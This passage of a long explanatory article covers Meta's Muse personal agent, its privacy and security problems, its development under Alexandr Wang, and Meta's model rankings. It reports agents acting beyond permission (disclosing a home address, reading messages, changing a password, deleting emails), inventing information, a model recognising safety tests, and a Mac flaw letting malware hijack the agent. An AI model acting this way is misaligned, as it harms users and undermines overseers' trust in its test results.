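The promise concerns advertising, not training. By default, Meta may use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models. Users can opt out, but many people never change a default setting. A default that favours the company also fits badly with a product Meta advertises as private.

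To address the larger worry, Meta promised a version called Muse Confidential VM for later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so that a technical barrier, rather than a promise, would keep Meta from reading the contents. Meta did not explain in the launch announcement how its model, which currently receives data from outside the machine, would work on conversations that the company cannot see. The strength of the barrier will depend largely on how Meta solves this problem.

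### The first complaints

Within weeks, users were describing more ordinary problems. Martin Shelton collected two cases on 30 September in *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*, part of Freedom of the Press Foundation's digital security newsletter. One man said he had asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer the man's home address. The buyer drove half an hour to pick up the keyboard, but Muse had not told the man that anyone was coming, so the buyer left angry and without it.

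This is one man's account, so it doesn't show how often such things happen, but it fits a gap in Meta's safeguards. The company names sending an email and making a purchase as actions that need approval. Agreeing to a sale and giving out an address can do as much harm, and Muse apparently did both without checking with the seller. He may have given it broad permission at the start to make selling the keyboard easier.

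In the other case, a technology columnist reported that Muse had read his private messages in Apple's Messages app without his explicit permission. Meta's central assurance is that users decide what Muse can see. If the columnist is right, either the control failed or he agreed to something without understanding it. The second explanation would reflect less badly on Meta's engineers, but users would still have reason to worry, because most of them know less about permission settings than a technology columnist does.

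Other people's privacy is a harder problem, because they haven't agreed to anything. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add information about their friends, relatives and contacts to Muse's memory. The sister with the broken teapot, for example, wrote to one person, but an agent she has never used read her message and may remember it. Only the user can opt out, check the log or tell Muse to forget something.

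Meta's own dinner party is an even better example. A list of friends' dietary restrictions can reveal that one of them is diabetic and another is an observant Muslim or Jew. A considerate host remembers such things too, but not on Meta's servers. People have stored each other's addresses and letters in email accounts for decades, but Muse can search all of this information, draw conclusions from it and act on them.

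### The flaw in the Mac app

On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Wardle once worked for NASA and the National Security Agency and founded the Objective-See Foundation. Columbus (2026) reported in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that malicious software already running on a Mac could use the flaw to take control of the owner's agent. Meta released a fix within a day.

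An attacker therefore had to get onto the Mac first, and could usually do a good deal of damage there without Muse. But Muse extended the damage beyond the computer. In Wardle's demonstration, a hijacked Muse session obtained the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and started a scan for Bluetooth devices near it. Gonzales (2026), in *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users*, described the danger as the abuse of permissions that users had already granted. Someone who had connected only a calendar would have had much less to lose than someone who had connected everything.

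The flaw also bypassed much of the design that Sheasha describes. The Sentinel protects a user whose agent has read something malicious, but an intruder who controls the agent through the user's own app looks like the user, and could presumably approve any action that needed the user's approval.

Meta fixed the flaw quickly, which counts in its favour, and one flaw in a new app is not surprising. Columbus found a more lasting problem in workplaces, where security teams had no central view of what employees had let Muse access. Two weeks later, Meta released a connector for the accounting software QuickBooks. If a bookkeeper connects her firm's accounts to her personal agent, the people responsible for protecting those accounts may not know.

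### Amazon's block

Amazon blocked Muse from its store on the day of Wardle's disclosure, according to Dina (2026) in *Meta jumps 11% as investors bet on its Muse agent*. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse entirely, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Meta refused, according to Kitson (2026) in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*, and Amazon then shut the agent out. Shoppers who tried to use Muse there received an automatic message that called it unauthorised.

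Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. These concerns have substance, because a shop that lets an agent into a customer's account has to rely on safeguards that another company built, and Wardle's disclosure had just given Amazon a reason to doubt them. But Amazon also has a commercial interest in the block. Bishop placed the dispute in a wider fight over who controls the shopping experience, and the relationship with the customer, when an agent does the buying. Amazon sells advertising in its search results, and those ads are of little use if an agent goes straight to a $48 teapot.

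Meta's refusal fits its general position on access. In his launch message, Zuckerberg told users that they choose which apps and services Muse can use. On that view, a customer who may shop on Amazon may also send an agent to shop for her, and Amazon has no more say over that than over her choice of browser. Amazon holds that an agent needs the store's permission as well as the customer's.

The outcome will affect more companies than Meta. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported in late September that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has gone further and warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, so a user who asks Muse to book a table could lose her Resy account.

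The block was still in force when Kitson wrote on 25 September. Muse would have to find another shop for the sister's present, or the user would have to buy the teapot on Amazon herself.

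## Who built Muse, and what was Wang's part?

Wang ran the division that made Muse and was in charge of the AI models that power it. Nat Friedman, who leads MSL with Wang, was in charge of the product, and Wang credits him with its unifying idea. Zuckerberg paid for the work and decided when to release it.

Most of what outsiders know about the making of Muse comes from the people who made it, speaking after it had become popular. Wang gave the fullest account in an interview with David Senra, released on 11 October 2026, the day after the Globes profile. In the Chinese translation that Huxiu published, Senra says they are recording on the fifteenth anniversary of Steve Jobs's death, 5 October. The New York Times reported on 9 October that Zuckerberg had released Muse despite known safety problems, so Wang gave his account before that report appeared.

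### An aim without a product

Wang traces Muse to a memo by Zuckerberg on "personal superintelligence", which Wang, Friedman and some colleagues helped to write. Wang dates the memo to June 2025. The New York Times dated it to July and counted 616 words, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta发布AI智能体Muse* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the newspaper's report. These were probably two documents, because the staff memo that announced MSL on 30 June already gave personal superintelligence as the lab's aim, and Zuckerberg set out the idea separately the following month.

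His long essay on the same subject is a separate text, from 10 August 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) described it in Fortune as a domestic vision, with an assistant that is there while its owner sleeps, lifts weights and bakes cookies with a daughter. Meta already had a working agent by then, so the essay is not evidence of foresight.

The 2025 documents are better evidence, but they state an aim without specifying a product. At the launch, Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* presented Muse as what Zuckerberg had had in mind more than a year earlier. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president for AI products, was more careful, telling The New York Times that the team had always had something like Muse in view but could not have said what it would look like. Shah's account fits the new team's first release. In September 2025 it launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos that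 critics attacked for its poor quality, and it is hard to see that as a step towards an agent that answers email.

### Friedman and OpenClaw

In November 2025 an Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger, released OpenClaw, an agent that can write code and operate a computer. OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can download and change it for free. Developers in Silicon Valley took it up quickly, and many ran it on a Mac mini, a small Apple desktop computer. Shah told The New York Times that OpenClaw made Meta's executives see that a personal agent was what they had been looking for and would be the next big consumer product.

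By Wang's account, Friedman was the first person at MSL to use OpenClaw seriously, and he trusted it completely. He connected it to his home cameras and told it he wanted to drink more water. It sent him a picture of himself with a bottle and praised him. Another time, while he was discussing his sleep with it, OpenClaw rerouted his self-driving Tesla to a grocery store so that he could buy magnesium. Friedman ordered 200 Mac minis and had them stacked outside his office for employees to take.

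Friedman introduced Wang to OpenClaw and was beside him when he installed it. He suggested a prompt he had written, which made the agent question its user in several rounds and write a psychological analysis. The agent could also search Wang's emails and photos. Wang compared the result to three years of therapy in a single conversation. For several weeks, the two men spent nearly all their spare time with their agents.

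Zuckerberg was experimenting too. He told Cheeky Pint that he had OpenClaw coach him in mixed martial arts "before we even had Muse working". Cameras in his gym filmed him, and the agent had to process the video and give advice during the one-minute break between rounds. He still uses this as an informal test of Muse. Wang, sitting next to him, said he hadn't known it was a test.

None of them could have missed the danger, because in February 2026 OpenClaw started deleting Summer Yue's emails and she could not stop it from her phone. She had to run to her Mac mini.

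Muse clearly drew on OpenClaw, and Friedman has acknowledged it. After the launch, users noticed that some of Muse's system files had the same names and contents as OpenClaw's, including SOUL.md, a text file that sets an agent's personality, values and limits. Friedman replied in a post that ClawBeat used as a headline, *We built muse from scratch, but it is definitely inspired by OpenClaw* (2026). He added that Steinberger "got those things exactly right", according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article. Steinberger, who now works at OpenAI, therefore deserves a good part of the credit for the idea of Muse.

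### The board memos and the prototype

In February 2026, Wang and Friedman both wrote to Meta's board ahead of a meeting. Wang argued in his memo that a very capable agent was, in many ways, the end point of consumer products. He presumably meant that people would have little use for separate shopping, travel and email apps if one agent could operate all of them.

Friedman wrote two memos, "The Claw's the Law" and "Trust Is a Must", and Wang told Senra that they became the basis of the product. MSL then tried to copy what people loved about OpenClaw and make it safe enough for people who would never install OpenClaw themselves. The memos are not public, but their titles fairly describe that goal.

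A team built a prototype in one to two weeks, and Friedman demonstrated it to the board. It already had a furry mascot called Jolly, an early version of the hardware accessory Muse Charm, and many of the finished product's design decisions. Wang said the prototype was impressive when it worked, but that most of the time it did not.

In an interview on 25 September, Zuckerberg said that he, Friedman and Wang had put together an early version at home from open-source tools, 龙玥 reported in *扎克伯格谈Muse* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. This differs from Wang's account, but both could be right if Zuckerberg was describing the three men's experiments before the team started work.

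The New York Times reported that the first Muse ran on Anthropic's models until Meta's own model, Muse Spark, was ready in April. The model that impressed the board was therefore probably a competitor's, and Wang's half of the lab had little to do with the demonstration. His half mattered much more over the next seven months, which were spent largely on retraining the model when the agent made mistakes. Meta could give a competitor's model instructions, but could not freely retrain it.

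### Personal agents before coding

The decision to build a personal agent was unfashionable. In February 2026 Anthropic was far ahead in coding agents, which write and test software, and its revenue from them was growing fast. Wang recalled that many people in the industry thought coding agents were the only AI product worth competing over.

Wang thought Meta should compete where it was already strong. About 3.5 billion people use its apps every day, mostly for their friends and interests, and few of them want help with software. This is a good argument, though also a convenient one for a company that had fallen behind in coding. The strategy was also risky, because enthusiasm for OpenClaw faded during the spring as users tired of its breakdowns. People at MSL worried that interest in personal agents had already peaked. Wang answered that the idea was sound but nobody had yet made it work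 reliably.

Meta kept working on coding. It offers a coding tool called Muse Code, and a personal agent also needs to program. To coach Zuckerberg between rounds, for example, Muse has to write its own software for handling the video, though he never sees the code.

Zuckerberg thought models trained mainly for coding lacked tact. In his September interview, he gave the example of an agent that is booking a restaurant table and has access to the fact that one of the diners is pregnant or has an allergy. The agent should get the table while revealing as little as possible. People do this without thinking, but a company that trains its model on software has no particular reason to teach it.

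It is unclear how much of this strategy was Wang's and how much was Zuckerberg's. Wang says he made the case for Meta's consumer strengths before he joined, and he helped write the memo that turned it into policy. 龙's *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse* presents the choice largely as Wang's judgement, but it reports an interview with Wang himself. Zuckerberg had been running a consumer company for two decades and may not have needed much persuading.

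### The release test

The team began by listing in a spreadsheet more than 100 specific behaviours and abilities of a good personal agent, one per row. Wang told Senra that people's experience of Muse depended on whether the model finished tasks reliably, communicated clearly and came back to the user when it needed guidance. A row might therefore cover, for example, asking the user when an instruction is unclear.

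For each row, the team built an evaluation, a set of test tasks with a way to score the results. It also set a minimum score required for release and a higher score that counted as good.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team gives the model 200 unclear instructions and wants it to ask a question each time. The team sets the blocking level at 90% and the passing level at 97%. A model that asks in 160 cases scores 80%, so the team cannot release Muse, however well the model does on everything else. A score of 94% would no longer block the release, but the team would still need to raise it.

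The team ran each promising checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one stage of its training, through the whole spreadsheet. They then changed the training to improve the weak rows and tested the next checkpoint, checking that the other rows had not got worse.

Wang said that many checkpoints had about 80 rows in green and 20 in red, and that the team knew this was not good enough. It may sound like a strict standard, since most students would be happy with 80%. But an errand usually calls on several abilities in turn, and one failure can spoil it. Imagine that the 80 green behaviours work 99% of the time and the 20 red ones 70% of the time. The average looks excellent:

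0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × 70% = 93.2%

If an errand needs five of these behaviours, picked at random, and fails when any one of them fails, its chance of success is about 70% (0.932⁵). If all 100 behaviours worked 99% of the time, that chance would be about 95%.

An average also treats every failure as equal. A model that writes charming emails but buys things without asking might have a high average, even though the emails don't make up for the unwanted purchases. With a separate limit on each row, the team could not offset bad results in one row with good results in another.

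There was also a commercial reason to be strict. Wang said that many users had abandoned earlier agents because they were unreliable. According to 字母榜's *汪滔交底* (2026), another Chinese report of the interview, he said people start by giving an agent a very small task and hand over more only if it goes well.

The first checkpoint to pass every row was a specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 to software developers on 2 September, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported, and launched Muse six days later. Because the passing version was specially trained, developers may not have received the same model that ran the agent.

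Besides using the spreadsheet, the team repeatedly watched new users download Muse and start from scratch, and gave different users different model versions to compare how those users got on. Wang also said that as soon as he and his colleagues used the version that passed, they could tell it was much better than the earlier ones.

A limit on every row is a sensible design, and it probably explains much of why Muse worked better than OpenClaw for ordinary people. But a failure that nobody thought of has no row, and a team that trains against the same hundred tests for months may end up with a model that is good at those tests and less good at the behaviours they are meant to measure. The usual precaution is to hold some tasks back until the end, but Wang's account does not make clear whether the team did this.

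Later trouble with Muse points to another gap. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described posts in which Meta employees complained about the agent. One man, who used Muse to check weather and tides for fishing, received the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she did not remember giving it access to.

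A colleague offered an explanation for the Signal message. He had found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. That is a setting in the app, so a model could pass all hundred rows of the spreadsheet without anyone at Meta noticing the setting. The bank balances are harder to explain. The employee feared that they belonged to another user, which would suggest a fault in how Meta keeps accounts apart. But Muse had also given people made-up information about purchases, and may have invented the balances too. The spreadsheet should have helped catch invented figures, but it was probably the wrong place to look for a fault in how accounts are separated.

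### Ready in April, or in September?

Wang says Muse took seven months because the model needed that long to become reliable. His colleagues put more weight on safety and thought the product was ready sooner.

Shah told The New York Times that Meta had a version it could have released in April, when Muse Spark came out, and then spent months making sure the safety features worked. 字母榜 reported that Muse was more or less finished in May and cited a post by Vu Tran, a member of the team. Tran, who had founded a start-up and was used to releasing a product first and improving it later, wanted to get Muse out before competitors did, but Zuckerberg insisted on dealing with privacy and security first. A week after the launch, Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's public comments on the delay, which he made while arguing that AI companies have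 enough commercial and legal reasons to be careful without an industry-wide slowdown.

These accounts differ mainly in emphasis. An app can be finished while its model still fails a fifth of the tests, and Wang naturally remembers the tests because he was responsible for the model.

Reports from before the launch support the outline. They are especially useful because nobody knew at the time whether Muse would succeed:

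- On Meta's earnings call in April, Zuckerberg called OpenClaw "a very exciting glimpse" of what agents could do but its setup "pretty rough", according to The New Claw Times, a news site about OpenClaw.
- In May the Financial Times reported that Meta was building a personal assistant on Muse Spark, and The Information that it was training an agent code-named Hatch. Meta aimed to finish internal testing of Hatch by the end of June, The New Claw Times wrote in its summary of the two reports.
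- The Information's sources said that Meta wanted an alternative partly because OpenClaw was "far too complicated for most non-technical users", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’*.

Paul, reporting for Reuters, confirmed on launch day that Hatch was Muse. Independent reporting therefore supports Wang's account of where the idea came from, which model the agent ran on and roughly when the work took place, but he is the only source for the spreadsheet.

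How Muse came to be released is in dispute. In August, Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, was attracting attention with its own agent. Three people who knew about the meeting told The New York Times that Zuckerberg called in Wang and Friedman to discuss Instinct and said Muse could be released despite the risks. Two of the three said Wang and Friedman knew about problems in recent tests, including one in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. In tests with employees, Muse had also sometimes disobeyed instructions or steered people to fraudulent shops.

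Meta denied that Instinct had influenced the timing and pointed to the months of delay. Jornal 24 Horas' *Zuckerberg ignorou riscos de segurança para acelerar lançamento do Muse, diz jornal* (2026) repeats the account and the denial from the same newspaper report, without separate confirmation. Paul had written a month earlier that Meta was launching Muse despite concerns among its staff about how the agent handled sensitive data. Two news organisations therefore support the claim that people inside Meta were worried, but only one supports the claim that Zuckerberg acted out of fear of Instinct.

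The August meeting is hard to reconcile with Wang's spreadsheet. Muse could have passed every row and still had known risks if changing a password wasn't on the list, or if the incident involved an earlier version. But Wang did not say when the passing checkpoint appeared. If it came before the meeting, the team met its standard and Zuckerberg then accepted the remaining risk. If it came afterwards, the team was working towards a decision he had already made, and people in that position sometimes judge test results too generously. There is no evidence that anyone at Meta lowered a threshold.

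### Who did what

Wang says fewer than 200 people worked on Muse, counting both the model and the product. He also says more than 200 people report directly to him, nearly all of them researchers. So the smaller number probably covers those assigned to Muse and leaves out many who worked on the general model underneath it.

Wang doesn't claim to closely supervise 200 researchers, which no one could do. He compares his job at Meta to a coach's, whereas at Scale he had firm opinions about every detail. The researchers work in small groups, each with a technical lead who makes the main technical decisions. Wang expects most of their ideas to fail and thinks the few that succeed will make up for the rest. So other people made most of the detailed choices about how to train the model, and their names are mostly unknown. Tran, Shah and Sheasha have spoken in public, but they are not necessarily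 the most important.

Friedman's part is unusually clear. Wang told Senra that products from large organisations often turn into a patchwork because every product manager wants to add something, and that users can feel it. He wanted Muse to express a single point of view, and said that if one person's view runs through the whole product, it is Friedman's. Both 龙 and 字母榜 report this. The statement is more believable than most in the interview because Wang was giving Friedman credit that the press was already offering Wang himself, although it is easy to be generous after a success.

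Older documents also suggest that Friedman led the product work. According to Fortune (2025), the memo that set up MSL put him in charge of AI products and applied research. On 3 July 2025, a few days into the job, he posted that his work was to make AI products that billions of people would love to use. He reposted the message when Muse came out, adding, "I hope you like it!" The New York Times also found that Wang handled the models and Friedman the product.

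Zuckerberg funded the work heavily and also took part in it. He told Cheeky Pint that late in 2025, before anyone had seen the new models, Meta was preparing to commit "like, I don't know, like $100 billion, $200 billion". Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly took Wang aside at a meeting in Hawaii to tell him how bad it would be if the model failed, Witman reported. A Meta executive told the publication Big Technology that after Llama 4 Zuckerberg "went founder mode" and concentrated on getting the lab the computing power and researchers it needed. Zuckerberg was also among the first to test the idea, and he decided both to hold Muse back and to release it.

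Wang was therefore responsible for the models, much of the recruiting and some of the strategy. The models were a substantial contribution, since the prototype, a clever design running on a borrowed model, broke most of the time. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), based on interviews with current and former employees and with associates of Wang, concluded in June that he had "begun to eke out results". This modest judgement deserves more weight than the praise that came in October, because it was made before anyone knew the agent would be popular.

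It is therefore fair to say that Wang is "behind" Muse in the way a studio head is behind a film. He did not invent the personal agent, and he was not Muse's main designer. Globes' headlines, which name only him, could easily make readers think he was both.

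## Did Wang's models put Meta back in the AI race?

By the time Globes published its profile, Meta's models could compete with the best, but none led the field. In the latest independent ranking, from late October, Meta was again behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and at best tied with Google.

Being in the AI race could also mean having a product that millions of people use, or investors who expect AI to make money. A company can have both while paying to use other companies' models. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said its developers used models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Meta's own. He still wanted Meta to have a competitive model, partly because having one limits what suppliers can charge. Wang's main job was to provide that model.

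### Muse Spark and the legacy of Llama 4

Bosworth also explained why Llama 4 had failed. A lab normally has some people improving its current model and others trying out ideas for later ones. He said Meta put all the ideas meant for later models into Llama 3 and had nothing comparable left for Llama 4, which fell behind on reasoning, among other things. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers, and can change its approach if the first one fails.

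Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, was Meta's first reasoning model. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta said it had spent nine months rebuilding its methods from scratch, including how it designed the model and selected training data. Ars Technica mentioned "early research challenges" in June, so the work was probably less smooth than Meta made it sound.

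Meta kept Muse Spark small on purpose. Under what it calls a "scaling ladder", the lab checks that its methods work on one model before training a larger one. This approach suited Wang, who had never trained a frontier model, because mistakes cost less on a small one. Meta said the new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

At first, the public could use Muse Spark only through Meta's AI assistant, though Meta let a few partners build it into their software. On Meta's own tests, Muse Spark was close to its rivals but not generally ahead. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 92.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On HealthBench Hard, a medical test, it scored 42.8%, the best of the four. Meta acknowledged that the model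 was weaker at coding and at long agent tasks.

Many people had reason to doubt these numbers, because some of Meta's published scores for Llama 4 came from special versions of the model, each tuned for a particular kind of task. The version that ordinary users received did worse. Kahn writes that Meta later admitted this, and VentureBeat also refers to its "admissions of gaming benchmarks". In 2025 Meta had denied a different accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on the test questions.

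Outside tests soon supported the new scores. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results into a single figure, its Intelligence Index. Muse Spark scored 52, fourth behind the same three rivals, according to FlowVideo's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* concluded from independent testing that Meta was closing the gap, "at least for now". Meta's own table had also shown it losing on a well-known test, which helps its credibility.

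The profile's claim that Wang "brought Meta back into the AI race" was six months old when Globes printed it. Kahn had written in April that Muse Spark seemed to put Meta back in the race if independent experts confirmed its scores. Gizmodo's *Meta’s First AI Model From Its Superintelligence Lab Doesn’t Exactly Spark Joy* also described Meta as back, but said Muse Spark was not yet challenging for first place in most categories.

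The newsletter Understanding AI suspected that Muse Spark's test scores overstated how useful it was in practice. It thought Meta was not yet as good as Anthropic or OpenAI at post-training, the later stage that makes a knowledgeable model resourceful and pleasant to work with. It predicted that Meta's devotion to metrics would help it catch up but would be a poor guide once it was close to the leaders.

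Apollo Research, an outside group that evaluates AI models, also found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which makes good results on safety tests less reassuring. Meta investigated and found early signs that this affected a small subset of behavioural tests, but decided it was no reason to hold back the release. The finding is weak evidence about Muse Spark's ability at science or coding.

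### Third place in September

Meta released three more versions of Muse Spark before the profile appeared. Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July, and Meta said it beat Google's latest Gemini on tests of coding and reasoning, as Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*. For the first time, developers could pay to use Meta's models in their own software. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the model as strong at using tools but "roughly second-tier" in overall intelligence, and cheaper than its peers. Muse Spark 1.2 followed on 5 August with Muse Code, according to Laurent (2026) in *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide*.

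Muse Spark 1.3 did best. Artificial Analysis gave its strongest setting a score of 62 on 2 September, the day the model was released. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 ranked higher. Meta was therefore ahead of both OpenAI and Google on an independent test, 15 months after Wang arrived. This was the best evidence for the profile's claim available when Globes published it.

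One weakness of the result is that the setting that scored 62 was in limited preview for Meta's partners, so most developers could not use what Artificial Analysis had measured. Unlike with Llama 4, this was publicly known at the time.

Two days later, Artificial Analysis replaced part of the index with harder tasks and gave more weight to private tests to prevent gaming, because public questions can end up in a model's training data. The company had been planning the changes for months and wasn't reacting to Meta's score, but Meta's 62 can't be compared with later results.

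### Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October, too late to support the profile's claim. Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder in their own products. Only Muse Code subscribers can use Muse Wonder Full.

In its launch post, Meta claimed the best results in the field on important tests of personal and professional agents, memory and coding. The tests included legal work from source documents and long software projects. Meta emphasized memory and persistence, meaning the ability to recall what matters about a user and to keep going when a first attempt fails. Both would help Muse, and Meta plans to give the new model to the agent's paying subscribers first. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that Meta trains its models from start to finish to be good personal agents, and that Wang had focused from the beginning on how they handle images and video.

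Outside results were good at first. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. This tied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and was two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) also judged the models competitive, but criticized their pricing and lack of support for business customers.

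In the launch post, Meta also responds to the distrust that Llama 4 left behind. People in the field complain of "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on popular tests at the expense of everything else. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full on two groups of tasks. One group resembled the tasks it had focused on in post-training, and the other consisted of tasks it had not focused on. It ran each model at several levels of effort, letting it work longer each time, and plotted the scores on one group against the scores on the other.

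With extra effort, both models' scores on the familiar and unfamiliar tasks rose together. If Meta had merely drilled the models, the familiar-task scores should have risen much more. Muse Wonder Full also did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its familiar-task score would have predicted, based on Muse Spark 1.3's results. Meta says this is because the new models start from a larger and stronger base, which lets more of what they learn in post-training carry over.

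The experiment tests the right thing, but Meta chose the tasks and compared only its own two models. At most, it shows that Muse Wonder Full is less narrow than Muse Spark 1.3, but not how either compares with Claude or GPT on tasks that none of the labs had prepared for.

### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October, also after the profile, Meta released a model that anyone can download. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the August version of Muse Spark, which Meta had since replaced twice. According to 凤凰网's *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026), Wang said in an interview that Meta does not generally give away its strongest models, for safety and capability reasons, but intends to keep releasing good ones. The licence for this model has some commercial restrictions, though many developers can use it for free.

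Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. For each token, a word or part of a word, it uses only 42 billion of them:

42 ÷ 816 ≈ 5%

It can do this because it is a mixture of experts. As gen-ai.news' *Welcome Muse Spark Open* (2026) explains, such a model contains many smaller networks and sends each piece of input through only some of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs and has a lot to do with how much it can know. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes.

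Meta's own example shows why this is useful. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company says the model runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model needs 816 gigabytes, which fits in their combined memory. The chip in these computers can read about 1,200 gigabytes a second, so reading the 42 gigabytes of active parameters takes roughly 0.035 seconds, which would allow up to 28 tokens a second. If the model used every parameter for each token, it could produce only one or two tokens a second.

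The title of Meta's post is accurate but incomplete. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by "quite some margin". He thought Muse Spark Open and Beam, from the American company Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

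The claim covers only US models, however. Without those two models, Lambert wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. The Chinese technology site 智东西 reported that Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark Open 39 points, against 46 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 45 for GLM-5.3, both Chinese. In Meta's own table, Muse Spark Open led on two tests, one of them about using tools, but lost on long software projects and professional work to GLM-5.3, released in August, and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, released in July.

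### Meta's place in December

The newest full ranking is the fifth version of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October. It gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability, and 60% of it relies on private questions or answers. The scores below are for each model's highest tested setting. Meta's scores come from *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 9 November.

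| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | – |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |

Muse Wonder Full is missing from the table because Artificial Analysis did not give its total in either article. Its score can't be above 50, since Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Gemini 4 Argon came sixth. Two weeks earlier, Muse Wonder Full had scored 56 on the older index and beaten GPT-6 Astra.

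Given Meta's history, a fall of at least six points in two weeks raises the suspicion that Meta prepared its models for the kind of test in the older index. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, fell too, from 3 points behind the leader to 12. A quarter of the new index is science, including research problems in physics, which a company training a personal agent has little reason to prioritize. Muse Wonder Full was still the best model at GDP.pdf, a test of answering questions from long documents. That result fits Meta's aims better than it fits the idea that the model is good only at familiar tests.

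Muse Wonder's price is harder to excuse. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher at less than a fifth of the price per task, so a developer would need a special reason to pick Meta's model.

Meta leads among cheap models. Muse Ember, released in November, matches Claude Haiku 5.5 for a third of the cost. It ties with Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests of office work. It contains less knowledge than similar models and declined to answer 64% of the questions on a test of facts, but it made things up half as often as Haiku.

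In the October ranking, Muse Wonder Full was at least eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Its gap with the best models is probably wider now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But for a free consumer agent, a cheap model that is good enough may be more useful than an expensive, top-ranked one. Meta intends to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone who uses Muse.

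## Why did Wang's rise cause resentment inside Meta?

In its standfirst, Globes says Wang caused resentment among Meta's employees but doesn't explain why. Other reporters describe two separate conflicts. Some of Meta's AI researchers objected to working under a newcomer who had never done research. Then, in 2026, thousands of other employees became angry about layoffs, forced transfers and the recording of their computer use. Zuckerberg and other executives made most of the decisions that angered them, although several of those decisions helped the models Wang was building.

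### A newcomer in charge of researchers

Wang's researchers work in a part of MSL known inside Meta as TBD, according to 龙. Researchers elsewhere in the company had some reason to feel demoted, because the newcomers in TBD earned more and reported directly to the chief AI officer.

The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research since 2013 and has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He suddenly had to report to Wang, who is more than 35 years younger. LeCun left at the end of 2025 to launch a start-up. According to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), he told the Financial Times that Wang "learns fast" but has "no experience with research", and that Wang was pursuing "a dead end".

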